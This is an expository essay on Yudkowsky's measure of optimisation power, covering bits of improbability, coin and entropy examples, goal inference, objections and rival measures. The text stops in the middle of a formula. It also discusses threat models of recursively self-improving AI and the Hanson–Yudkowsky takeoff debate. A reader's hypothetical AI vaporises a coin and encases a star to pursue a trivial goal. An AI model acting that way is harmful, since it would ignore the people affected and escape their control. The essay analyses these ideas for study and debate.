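# Optimisation power and the growth of intelligence, from replicators to minds

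## Search, selection and the questions at issue

An optimisation process makes outcomes that rank high on some ordering much more probable than they would otherwise be. An engineer designing a pump is carrying one out. The artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of essays in 2008 that natural selection is also an optimisation process, although nobody steers it. He read the history of life, brains and technology as the work of successive optimisation processes, some of which built the next. He argued that progress sped up most on the rare occasions when the search method itself improved, and that an AI able to redesign its own way of searching would break with the earlier pattern. The account involves evolutionary biology, information theory and the economics of growth as well as AI, and the quality of the evidence varies greatly between its parts.

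### The jumbled car

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduces the concept of optimisation power with the example of a car and a person who wants to travel. If the car were taken apart and its parts put back together at random, the result would almost certainly not move, and would hardly ever amount even to a cart on wheels. The example contains everything the concept needs. All the ways of putting the parts together make up the search space, the set of possible outcomes or designs that a process could arrive at. The traveller's wishes supply a preference ordering, which ranks the arrangements from useless to excellent. Random assembly is the baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes assumed without the optimisation process. The optimisation process consists of the designers, factories and knowledge that produced the car.

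The car is extremely improbable relative to the baseline, but routine given a car industry. These claims are consistent because the improbability in question is always relative to a baseline. The choice of baseline therefore matters. The same car is far more improbable relative to a random jumble of atoms than to a random jumble of parts, because starting with parts assumes that pistons and wheels already exist.

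In his September 2008 essay *Optimization*, Yudkowsky used the example of a Toyota Corolla, which he estimated to contain roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Nearly all arrangements of those atoms are not vehicles. Most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. For example, randomly rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner would usually stop it from cooling the car. But some arrangements would be faster, safer and cheaper to run, so the Corolla is optimised without being optimal. Even a crude wooden wagon counts as optimised, since random sawing and nailing would not produce one. Plans can be described in the same way as designs, with possible futures as the search space. In chess, for example, few of the legal moves open to a player lead to a win.

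Yudkowsky counts improbability in bits, a unit from information theory in which one bit is one halving of the possibilities. In his simplest case, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), someone forces a switch to 1 when nobody knows whether it stands at 0 or 1. This reduces two possibilities to one, which is one bit. Singling out one item among eight takes three halvings, or three bits. Twenty halvings reduce 1,048,576 possibilities to one, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion target about 40. Bits keep enormous odds readable, and when independent improbabilities multiply, their bits add. Yudkowsky defines optimisation power as how improbable it is, in bits, that the baseline would produce an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

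### Selection without foresight

Rabbits, unlike cars, have no designer. Yudkowsky reports that when he lectures on improbable designs, someone usually remarks that creationists argue in the same way, saying that shaking a box of atoms will never produce a rabbit. He agrees that a rabbit is unlikely to arise by chance alone, but replies that creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and eliminates others for reasons that are not random.

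The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated what such a process requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates. Biologists call this success in leaving descendants fitness.
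3. Inheritance: the fitness of parents correlates with the fitness of their offspring.

While all three hold, the population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he proposes two replacements for it. The exact wording matters, because Lewontin's third condition requires offspring to resemble their parents in fitness, not only in appearance. When individuals that carry two different versions of a gene do best, a population can reach a balance and stop changing, because some individuals still outbreed others but the offspring of the fittest are no fitter than anyone else's.

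Lewontin's list omits much that people associate with Darwin. It specifies no mechanism of heredity, so both genes and cultural transmission qualify. It doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. In a made-up example, one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. In an hour the fast strain multiplies eightfold and the slow strain fourfold, so the ratio of fast cells to slow ones doubles every hour. If the fast strain starts as one cell in a million, a rarity of about 20 bits, then after twenty hours and twenty doublings of the ratio, with broth still plentiful, it makes up about half of the culture.

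Selection optimises in that sense. The ordering is an observer's ranking of variants by reproductive success, and the baseline is the mixture that would persist if every variant reproduced at the same rate, in this case one fast cell in a million. Selection makes the high-ranking variant common. Bacteria do not divide quickly in order to win, and the process has no foresight, so a mutation that would help only in a thousand generations gains no advantage from that now. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, reads a later version of Lewontin's principles as a conditional statement, which requires no goal: if a population meets the conditions, it changes.

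Yudkowsky draws only a limited comparison between natural selection and deliberate design. He calls natural selection an accidental optimisation process that simply began. He also concedes that neither evolution nor human beings have a consistent utility function, a single scale of value on which all their choices would make sense, so the label is an approximation for both. He similarly prefers "process" to "optimiser" because it covers both natural selection and the building of a nuclear power station, which requires an economy and a history of science, not just one person.

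Two cautions follow from Lewontin's paper. The first is that selection can act at several levels at once, and different levels may favour different variants. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal hereditary particle outside the cell nucleus crowds out the normal kind, but moulds that carry only the abnormal kind die. Selection among particles favours the abnormal particles and selection among moulds opposes them, so the question of what selection optimises here has no meaning until the level is specified. The second caution is that the three conditions guarantee only change. The bacteria in the broth come to divide faster without becoming more intricate, so an explanation of eyes and wings has to add something to the three conditions.

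### From Good to the debate of 2008

The forecast about AI is older than the theory of optimisation that Yudkowsky built around it. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to overtake human powers soon after they first appeared, and the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1959 described machines improving machines in a runaway process.

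Good connected the idea to evolution early on. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a baby as the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. He thought people could teach such a machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and that science would then develop far faster than ever before. He guessed 1978 as the date. His inference assumes that the time evolution spent on a step indicates how hard that step will be for engineers, and he offered no separate support for this premise. He allowed that machine intelligence might have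 a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

Later writers repeat the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

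The premises do not establish the conclusion. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small, slow or hard to achieve. If each generation needed ten times the effort of the last for the same small gain, and the designers did not speed up to match, machines would keep improving without an intelligence explosion. The conclusion needs a further argument that the returns on design effort do not fall too quickly.

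Yudkowsky looked for that argument in the history of life. He credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. His own contribution was to describe it in terms of search and optimisation, and to try to infer from the past what happens when a search process changes. In late 2008 he defended the argument on a blog against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own capabilities. Hanson found earlier descriptions of such a takeoff vague compared with the work of growth economists, and he pressed Yudkowsky for a theory that could be tested against historical data.

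### Four claims

Yudkowsky defended a chain of four claims, the first of which is that one measure covers both evolution and minds. If bits of improbability can describe both a butterfly and a bridge, it makes sense to ask which process optimises more, and with what resources. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can calculate the figure exactly outside small, formal problems. Whether the measure is sound even in principle is still under discussion. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposals, opens with the question of whether optimisation can have a universal scale, as information does with bits.

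The second claim is that replicators and selection explain functional complexity, the organisation of many parts that work together to do something, like the parts of an eye. A replicator causes copies of itself to be made, copying errors included. According to Yudkowsky, cumulative search began with the first replicator. In cumulative search, each new trial starts from the results of earlier successful ones. This claim is the most orthodox part of the account. It remains an open question how much of life's complexity selection explains, given that Lewontin's conditions guarantee only change, not complexity.

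The third claim is that changes in the search process explain the large accelerations in history. Yudkowsky separates the object level, what a search process produces, from the meta level, the search process itself. A cat belongs to the object level, while the much simpler cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it belongs to the meta level. New products usually open the way to further products without changing the search process. He compares this to a jumper who finds that good islands lie near better ones, but whose legs never change. Occasionally a product does change the process, as when sexual recombination changed how selection works on genes, or when writing and science changed how people make discoveries. If Yudkowsky is right, the large accelerations should trace back to such changes, so the claim is as much a matter for historians and palaeontologists as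 for theorists.

The last claim, the forecast, is that an AI able to rewrite its own design would grow in a new way. People have remade their tools and institutions, but they still think with brains built on the same plan as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls this a protected level, meaning a part of a search process that the products of the search do not alter. The AI would still depend on the laws of physics and, at first, on fixed machine code, but neither of those searches. It could improve every part of itself that did, so each gain in ability could help it make further gains. Yudkowsky expected this only above some threshold of ability, because a weaker system could no more improve itself than a chimpanzee could rewrite its own brain.

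One can accept the earlier claims in this chain and reject the later ones. A biologist who is sure that selection built the eye need not think that bits measure anything useful, and can consistently reject the forecast about AI. The later claims don't depend entirely on the earlier ones either. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without a theory of evolutionary epochs, so if history turned out not to follow changes in the search process, the forecast would lose one argument but still have his. Yudkowsky described his own step from the Earth's past to self-improving AI as reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best.

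Hanson told Yudkowsky that he disputed nothing important in Yudkowsky's history of the first replicator. But he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Whether a single AI would make that jump is a narrower question than whether a new kind of growth will occur, since self-improvement might accelerate across a whole economy of AI systems without any one of them pulling away from the rest.

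## Optimisation power in bits

The claim that one measure covers both butterflies and bridges needs a definition exact enough to calculate with. Yudkowsky gave one in *Optimization* and refined it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the baseline's chance of doing at least as well as the actual outcome. If x is the actual outcome and Y is an outcome drawn from the baseline:

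optimisation power of x = −log₂ P(Y ranks at least as high as x)

When the possibilities are finite and the baseline treats them all alike, the probability is the number of outcomes at least as good as x, divided by the total number of outcomes. In a continuous space, a weighting over regions replaces the count. The formula includes the outcomes that rank above x because a measure based on the exact outcome alone could not distinguish good results from bad ones. Any one string of coin tosses, for example, is as improbable as any other of the same length, so every string would get the same high score.

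### A row of coins

Suppose 20 coins lie in a row and someone prefers more heads to fewer. Each coin can lie in two ways, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings. If the row shows 18 heads, 211 strings do at least as well: 190 with exactly 18 heads, 20 with 19 and one with 20. That is about one string in 4,970, and the negative logarithm of this fraction is about 12.3 bits. The table gives the score for several outcomes, first with fair coins as the baseline and then with bent coins that each land heads 90% of the time.

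| Heads shown | Strings at least as good | Bits, fair coins | Bits, bent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 3.0 |

With bent coins, about two throws in three give at least 18 heads, so the score for the same row falls to 0.56 bits. If somebody bent the coins on purpose, the score includes the effect of that work only when the baseline is fair coins.

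The ordering matters as much as the baseline. If the owner of the coins preferred tails, the row with 18 heads would score about 0.00003 bits, because nearly every string would please the owner at least as much. The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. For an owner who prefers heads, moving from 18 heads to 20 therefore adds 7.7 bits, however much the owner cares about the last two coins.

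The ranking also has to be consistent. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky describes three versions of a gene, where A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A. A population that goes round this cycle keeps changing, but no ranking places each version above the one it displaces, so he does not call the change optimisation.

### Power without effort

Three people could each produce 18 heads and score the same 12.3 bits. The first turns the coins over by hand. The second throws the whole row repeatedly until at least 18 heads come up, which takes about 4,970 throws on average. The third throws once and gets lucky. Their scores are the same because the formula has no term for the number of trials, the time, the energy or the method.

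Readers objected to this at once. One commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* that search methods are often judged by how many trials they need, and that Yudkowsky's figure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Another commented on *Optimization* that if the resources used don't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search. Checking every string of 20 coins is certain to find the one with all heads, so it scores the full 20 bits. For 100 coins the same method would score 100 bits, but it could need 2¹⁰⁰ checks, far more than any computer could make.

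The objection is a good reason to distinguish two quantities, which a later commenter on the essay called power and effort. An observer can estimate power from what a process does to the world, without knowing how the process works. Effort depends on the method, and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources each round uses. Natural selection can have great power in this sense while requiring an enormous amount of effort.

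To separate the quality of a decision from luck, Yudkowsky applies the calculation to plans instead of outcomes. He asks what fraction of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's, where expected utility is the average value of a plan's results, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging requires numbers for how much better one result is than another, so a ranking is no longer enough. It also requires probabilities, and an observer may have worse ones than the planner. The observer will then underrate the plan, and the main sign of the mistake is that the planner keeps doing better than the observer expected.

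### Entropy and waste heat

The score is closely related to entropy, a concept from physics that information theory uses to measure uncertainty in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Twenty coins have 20 bits of entropy if every arrangement of heads and tails is equally likely. If someone ensures that at least 18 show heads, and each of the 211 qualifying arrangements is equally likely, the entropy falls to about 7.7 bits. The reduction of 12.3 bits equals the score for 18 heads. Yudkowsky therefore describes optimisation power as negative entropy relative to a preference ordering.

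This seems to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system does not fall. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, explains the law with a toy refrigerator. The refrigerator has two parts, X with eight possible states and Y with four. X starts in state 1, while Y could start in any of its four states, so the pair has four possible starting states. Under the laws of physics, distinct starting states never merge into one, because the total volume of possible states stays constant (Liouville's theorem). But uncertainty can move from one part to the other. In the example, Y always ends in state 1, and X ends in state 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on where Y began. This moves two bits of entropy from Y to X.

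In practice the total goes up because people lose track of details. An observer who remembers only that X has left state 1 must allow for seven states, or 2.8 bits, whereas one who kept careful track would have to allow for only four states.

Optimisation moves entropy from one part of a system to another, as the refrigerator does, except that somebody cares about only one of the parts. In the switch example from *Measuring Optimization Power*, forcing an unknown switch to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty, and at least one bit has to appear somewhere else, for example in a photon of waste heat. If the fate of the world depends on the switch, the disorder has moved from a variable that people care about to one that they don't, and total physical entropy has not fallen. Looking at the switch beforehand does not avoid this, because the record of its old position then carries the missing bit.

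Yudkowsky concludes from this that optimisation is possible only because preferences pick out some features of the world and ignore the rest. If someone cared as much about the exact state of every stray photon as about the switch, setting the switch correctly would spoil something equally important. Thermodynamics sets only a minimum for the heat released. A hand that turns over 20 coins gives off vastly more than that minimum, and none of this heat counts towards the optimisation score.

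### Inferring an unknown ordering

So far the ordering has been given as part of the problem. An observer who meets an unfamiliar process has to infer the ordering from the process's behaviour, and doing so is worthwhile only if it helps with prediction.

Yudkowsky's standard illustration in *Belief in Intelligence* is a drive to the airport in a strange city with a local friend at the wheel. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination. Similarly, a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, cannot foresee his moves and would guess the same moves for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player means expecting the game to end in one of his many possible winning positions. Ordinary forecasts normally require following the intermediate steps, such as the collisions that determine where billiard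 balls will stop.

A reader of that essay replied that this was not strange, since a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of forecast. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on or off, because the thermostat responds to whatever disturbs the temperature. The comparison shows that this kind of prediction does not depend on assuming a mind.

Hanson objected under *Optimization* that unless an observer inferring goals starts with a fairly narrow idea of what preferences are likely, any behaviour can pass for the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with 30 coin flips that give a random-looking string, which a mind might have wanted exactly as it came out.

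His answer is a test based on description length. Suppose one person has to send another a full record of what happened, in as few bits as possible. A statement of a process's goal and power is justified if including it makes the whole message shorter. For the 30 flips it doesn't, because listing the string takes 30 bits, and describing a mind that wanted exactly this string takes the same 30 bits plus extra bits to mention the mind.

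If the same string turned up ten times, listing every result would take 300 bits, while the goal would need to be stated only once. But the message "the row always shows this string" would be just as short without mentioning a goal, so saying that something wants the string would still add nothing. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always comes up heads. The goal becomes useful when the observer can interfere. If the observer scrambles the coins in a new way each time, they may be able to predict the final string but not which coins will turn or in what order. They can then give a short description of the end but not of the steps.

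In real cases, the observer starts out knowing neither the goal nor the power of an optimisation process. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer that such a process is present, some to identify its preference ordering and some to estimate its strength. The hypothesis must then improve predictions of the remaining evidence by enough to outweigh its added complexity. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky added that most things worth describing as optimisation processes have preferences that last longer than the interval between observations, and that expecting such stability is enough to begin with.

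A high score alone does not prove that an optimiser was at work. Yudkowsky writes that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation processes, but one reader noted that the inference also depends on how probable the event would be if an optimiser were at work. If any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits counts against its presence, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

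Yudkowsky's essay *Recognizing Intelligence* (November 2008) considers the hardest case, a machine on an alien planet whose purpose is unknown. A visitor finds gears that mesh perfectly and flexible cables that superconduct at high temperature. The visitor can still see that the machine solves intermediate problems, such as carrying force or current, that arise for many different purposes. Hard metal is likewise useful for almost any goal that stays the same over time.

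This inference still assumes that the aliens' goals have some regularity. If their preferences changed at random from moment to moment and place to place, dust would be as likely as gears to be their work, and no observer could detect that they had succeeded. Several readers thought this was close to the old argument that living things must have a designer. One of them pointed out that an unintelligent process had already produced meshing gears and electrical conductors on Earth. The visitor may therefore be justified in inferring optimisation, but would need further evidence to infer a mind.

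### Impressiveness and intelligence

The formula's scores don't match how people judge achievements. A reader's reply to Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds pleasant. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though writing a good song is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task.

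Yudkowsky accepted the contrast and explained it by the observer's own abilities. A person, unlike a snail, sees the short program for the first task without noticing any effort, and so treats the solution as obvious. If a mind could only submit whole strings to a sealed tester that answered pass or fail, the uniform string would be harder to find than a pleasant song. Another reader correctly objected that a tester that gave partial credit would make the uniform string easy to find again, but the measure deliberately leaves out how easy a space is to search by a given method.

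Impressiveness also depends on whose work the observer counts. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, had to find good moves afresh in every game. Its programmers did their work only once, so an onlooker who credits them will not be more impressed by the hundredth win than by the first. Yudkowsky concludes that impressiveness is a complicated quantity that involves facts about human beings, and that a theory should define it in terms of optimisation power, not the reverse.

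Intelligence is a separate concept, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in an ordering, which Deep Blue has on a chessboard. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, as well as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer who has looked at both can design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which works across many domains but is much slower and needs far more computation for a comparable result.

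Efficiency takes into account the resources a system uses, which optimisation power leaves out. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought these should count against the system, since they are resources it uses. He suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and some later writers on the intelligence explosion adopted that ratio as their definition of intelligence.

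Hanson soon pointed out a serious flaw in the ratio. In Yudkowsky's example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Because bits are logarithms, a target at 80 bits is about a trillion times rarer than one at 40. Random search would need about a trillion times as many trials to hit it, but the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

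Hanson preferred a production function, which describes how output on a task depends on each of the inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for minds in general, because memories and essays are not interchangeable units like bushels of wheat, and their market prices presuppose that someone has already judged their value intelligently. He admitted that dividing by total resources was handwaving, and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs cannot be ranked. He was more confident about particular comparisons, and wrote that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to those of biology. Nobody can run that experiment, and no calculation in bits supports his judgement.

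*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a later account in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the idea of steering but omits the arithmetic. It divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Good predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same world. Good steerers may pursue different outcomes, since skill at steering doesn't determine the goal, and two able generals can fight on opposite sides. Similarly, optimisation power can't be calculated until someone specifies a preference ordering over outcomes.

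Yudkowsky did not rest the forecast of an intelligence explosion on this definition. In 2013 he wrote that he had devised it for other purposes and that it might not suit the subject, because how narrow a target a search process hits does not correspond very directly to most of what history records. He thought it might be wiser to reason about growth from quantities that people can observe.

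## Hard cases for the measure, and rival measures

Yudkowsky's formula takes an outcome, an ordering and a baseline, and it gives a number for any combination of them, including unreasonable ones. When the number looks wrong, the problem may be the baseline, the ordering or the concept itself. Six examples from the debate over the formula help distinguish these problems.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a coin always lands heads. Against a baseline of fair coins, ten throws score 10 bits and a thousand throws score 1,000, though nobody is steering the outcome. That baseline is wrong because this coin lands heads without any steering. The correct baseline gives heads a probability of 1, so the score is zero. If a cheat made the coin to land heads, fair coins become a sensible baseline, and the score measures the cheat's success.

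Checkers raises the same issue. Researchers have written a program that provably plays without error from the standard starting position. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader wanted the measure to reflect how hard a space is to search. Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to imply, absurdly, that playing checkers now requires no optimisation power, because a known program does it as mechanically as water runs downhill. A later commenter sensibly concluded that the solver is the most powerful possible optimiser for the game, though perhaps not the most efficient. Someone who knows the program can predict perfect play, but the solver's power seems to vanish only if the baseline includes the program. The baseline has to leave it out, for example by choosing legal moves at random.

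A ball released on a hillside comes to rest at the bottom of the valley. If the valley has 1,024 equal patches and one of them is the lowest, the ball scores 10 bits against a baseline that makes every patch equally likely. Against a baseline that includes gravity and the slope, it scores zero. The choice of baseline depends on whether the concept of optimisation should include rolling downhill at all. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, counts the ball as optimising, without attributing feelings to it. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether the principle of least action, which physicists use to work out the paths of moving bodies, would then be infinitely intelligent, since its paths always beat the reader's own best attempts. Yudkowsky's test of description length gives a reason to say no. The equations of motion already predict both the path and the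 destination, so mentioning a goal does not make the description shorter.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan considers a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the cap makes one outcome much more probable, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's definition excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". This reasoning makes him uneasy, because he thinks a flawed optimiser should still count even if its source code makes its mistakes easy to predict. His other example, his own liver, has no such simple description. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, so it keeps his bank balance far higher than it would otherwise be. It still seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank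 balance.

One reader suggested calling such an object "downstream from an optimiser" of whatever quantity it raises. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The concept is flawed because comparing outcomes with and without an object can show that the object affects them, but not that it is doing the optimising.

Such comparisons can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He borrows a type of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Suppose a gardener keeps a flower bed watered, and a neighbour would take over at once if the gardener stopped. The bed would be no drier without the gardener, so the comparison does not count the gardener as an optimiser.

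The fifth case is a rich agent who buys the result. Hanson asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, without having become any cleverer. Conversely, a brilliant AI with no way to affect the outside world would score nothing. The formula correctly measures what happens to the world in both cases. The mistake is to treat the score as intelligence, and it helps to use a narrower baseline that compares the buyer's choice with random purchases made with the same money. If one in eight of those purchases would have turned out as well, the choice scores 3 bits and the rest of the score is due to the money.

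Finally, any outcome can score highly if someone chooses the preference ordering afterwards. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, so anyone who ranks the actual result first can credit the lottery with 23.7 bits of optimisation. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky proposes assigning probabilities to possible goals in advance, with very low ones for overcomplicated goals such as wanting six particular numbers on a particular date. Observers can also test a proposed goal against further behaviour. A reader asked whether another mind, watching someone flick a switch to save the universe, might see only a photon maximiser that hit the switch by accident. But a photon maximiser would have produced more photons by turning on a lamp.

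### Choosing the baseline

The coin and the checkers program are easy cases because it is clear what the baseline should leave out. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay that a reader quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), discusses a harder case. In Yudkowsky's example of the drive to the airport, the natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each junction. But the passenger does not believe the driver turns at random, and expects to arrive whichever turns the driver takes. To construct the baseline, the passenger has to forget the driver's competence while keeping everything else they know about the city, which requires having already identified the driver as an agent. *Meaning and Agency* concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

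The baseline is how often an outcome at least this good would occur without the optimiser, not how strongly an observer expects it. Critics who confuse the two have also complained that the score depends on what the observer knows, so that nothing would count as an optimiser to someone who could foresee everything. Suppose that when a cleaning robot stays in its cupboard, the floor is tidy on one evening in 1,024. A tidy floor on an evening when the robot works then scores 10 bits, even for an engineer who knew exactly what the robot would do. An experiment can supply the baseline in cases like this, but nobody can rerun the history of life without selection, so any total in bits for evolution depends on an assumed baseline.

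Treating all possibilities as equally likely also causes a problem because the size of the search space is often arbitrary. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of compressing the human genome into a short program. Searching all programs under 10 gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those under one gigabyte, since a sensible search starts with the short ones. But the wider limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution. A baseline that roughly halves a program's probability with each extra bit of length, known as a Solomonoff prior, avoids this because very long programs hardly count.

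### Value, evidence and effort

*Optimisation Measures* gives an example in which Yudkowsky's formula gives a higher score to the action with lower expected utility, because the formula ranks outcomes without weighing how far apart they are. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and the baseline makes them equally likely. A safe action guarantees the middle outcome, while a gamble gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The safe action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but the formula, averaged over the possible results, gives the safe action 0.58 bits and the gamble 0.79.

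Alex Altair, who researches the theory of optimisation, defends the use of orderings. An agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but a process can move up an ordering without making such choices, as natural selection does. On this view, the example shows only that optimisation differs from good decision-making.

The score can also be tiny when the effects are huge. A reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next throw. It vaporises the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery to power its search for evidence that the coin survived. It scores about one bit, because half of all throws would have satisfied it anyway. The score is correct for the AI's own ordering, but it would be little help to people nearby in judging how the AI would affect them.

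The reader who warned against treating a high score as proof of an optimiser compared the score to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. The strength of the evidence is instead the probability of the exact result with the optimiser divided by its probability without it. For the row with 18 heads, which scores 12.3 bits, a suspect who bends coins to land heads 90% of the time gives a ratio of about 1,570, or 10.6 bits of evidence. The reader accepted that the score might work as evidence if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but thought this assumption should be stated. The objection is sound, but it applies only to inferring an optimiser from the score, not to using the formula to measure achievement.

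One objection to the formula is that it ignores the resources a search uses. A defender in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* replied that these already affect the outcome, because an AI that spends all its time calculating, or lacks the memory to finish, achieves nothing and scores zero. This reply holds when the situation includes a deadline or some other limit, but two machines that both finish in time get the same score, however wasteful one of them is.

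One obvious repair is to divide optimisation by time. Dovetail's glossary, also called *Optimization*, defines optimisation power this way, by analogy with power in physics, which is energy per unit of time. But a commenter on *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* points out that this rate rises with clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

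Repetition raises the score too. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits, but 6 if it solves the puzzle twice. One reader proposed calling the total for a particular occasion "pressure exerted" and reserving "power" for the machine's expected average score.

*A universal score for optimizers*, a 2018 proposal, sought a metric that could show whether AlphaZero was better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. It describes a paradox in repeated games. Suppose a player picks a digit from 0 to 9 in each round and wins that many pounds. Always picking 8 is a mistake, but measured against random picks it scores 2.3 bits over one round and 15.7 over ten, and the score grows without limit. A player who never makes the best choice can therefore outscore one who makes it once. Comparing the player with randomly chosen programs, instead of randomly chosen moves, removes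 the paradox. "Always pick 9" is a short program with a fixed probability of being chosen, which limits the score of any strategy that does worse.

The most radical objection is that natural selection and human engineering do not belong on one scale. Evolution tests vast numbers of variants in parallel against many demands at once, and it keeps what works whether or not anyone could explain it. Engineers can consider only a few variables at a time, but they look for explanations, which let them scale up a design deliberately. Airliners are faster than birds but less agile, so neither is simply the better flier.

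*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* similarly urges caution about using evolution as an analogy for the development of AI. It uses the definition by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) of an optimiser as a system that searches internally for things such as outputs or plans that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Selection among rabbits involves no explicit representation of fitness.

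Yudkowsky can answer this objection only by conceding part of it. We can compare two products in bits only if we score both with the same ordering and the same baseline. An albatross and an airliner can each be scored on carrying a given load a given distance, but we can't say which of the processes that produced them optimises more until we specify the task. His fallback, a partial ordering, is compatible with this. One measure can therefore cover both evolution and minds, but only for one task at a time.

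### Measures that use utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a formula that uses utilities without depending on their units. The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so the score should stay the same if someone adds a constant to every utility or multiplies them all by the same positive number. A proposal that Altair made in 2012 fails this test. In the version that *Optimisation Measures* gives, where E_p[u] is the expected utility under the baseline and E_a[u] is the expected utility after the action, it is:

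(E_a[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|

An improvement from 10 to 20 scores 1. If someone adds 100 to every utility, the same improvement scores about 0.09.

The researcher John Wentworth converts utilities into bits by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average length of a message reporting the outcome in a code designed for those probabilities. But each unit of utility gained saves exactly one bit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits saved.

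A weighted version of Yudkowsky's formula passes the test. It measures every utility from that of the worst outcome, w, and replaces the probability of doing at least as well as x with a share of the baseline's expected utility:

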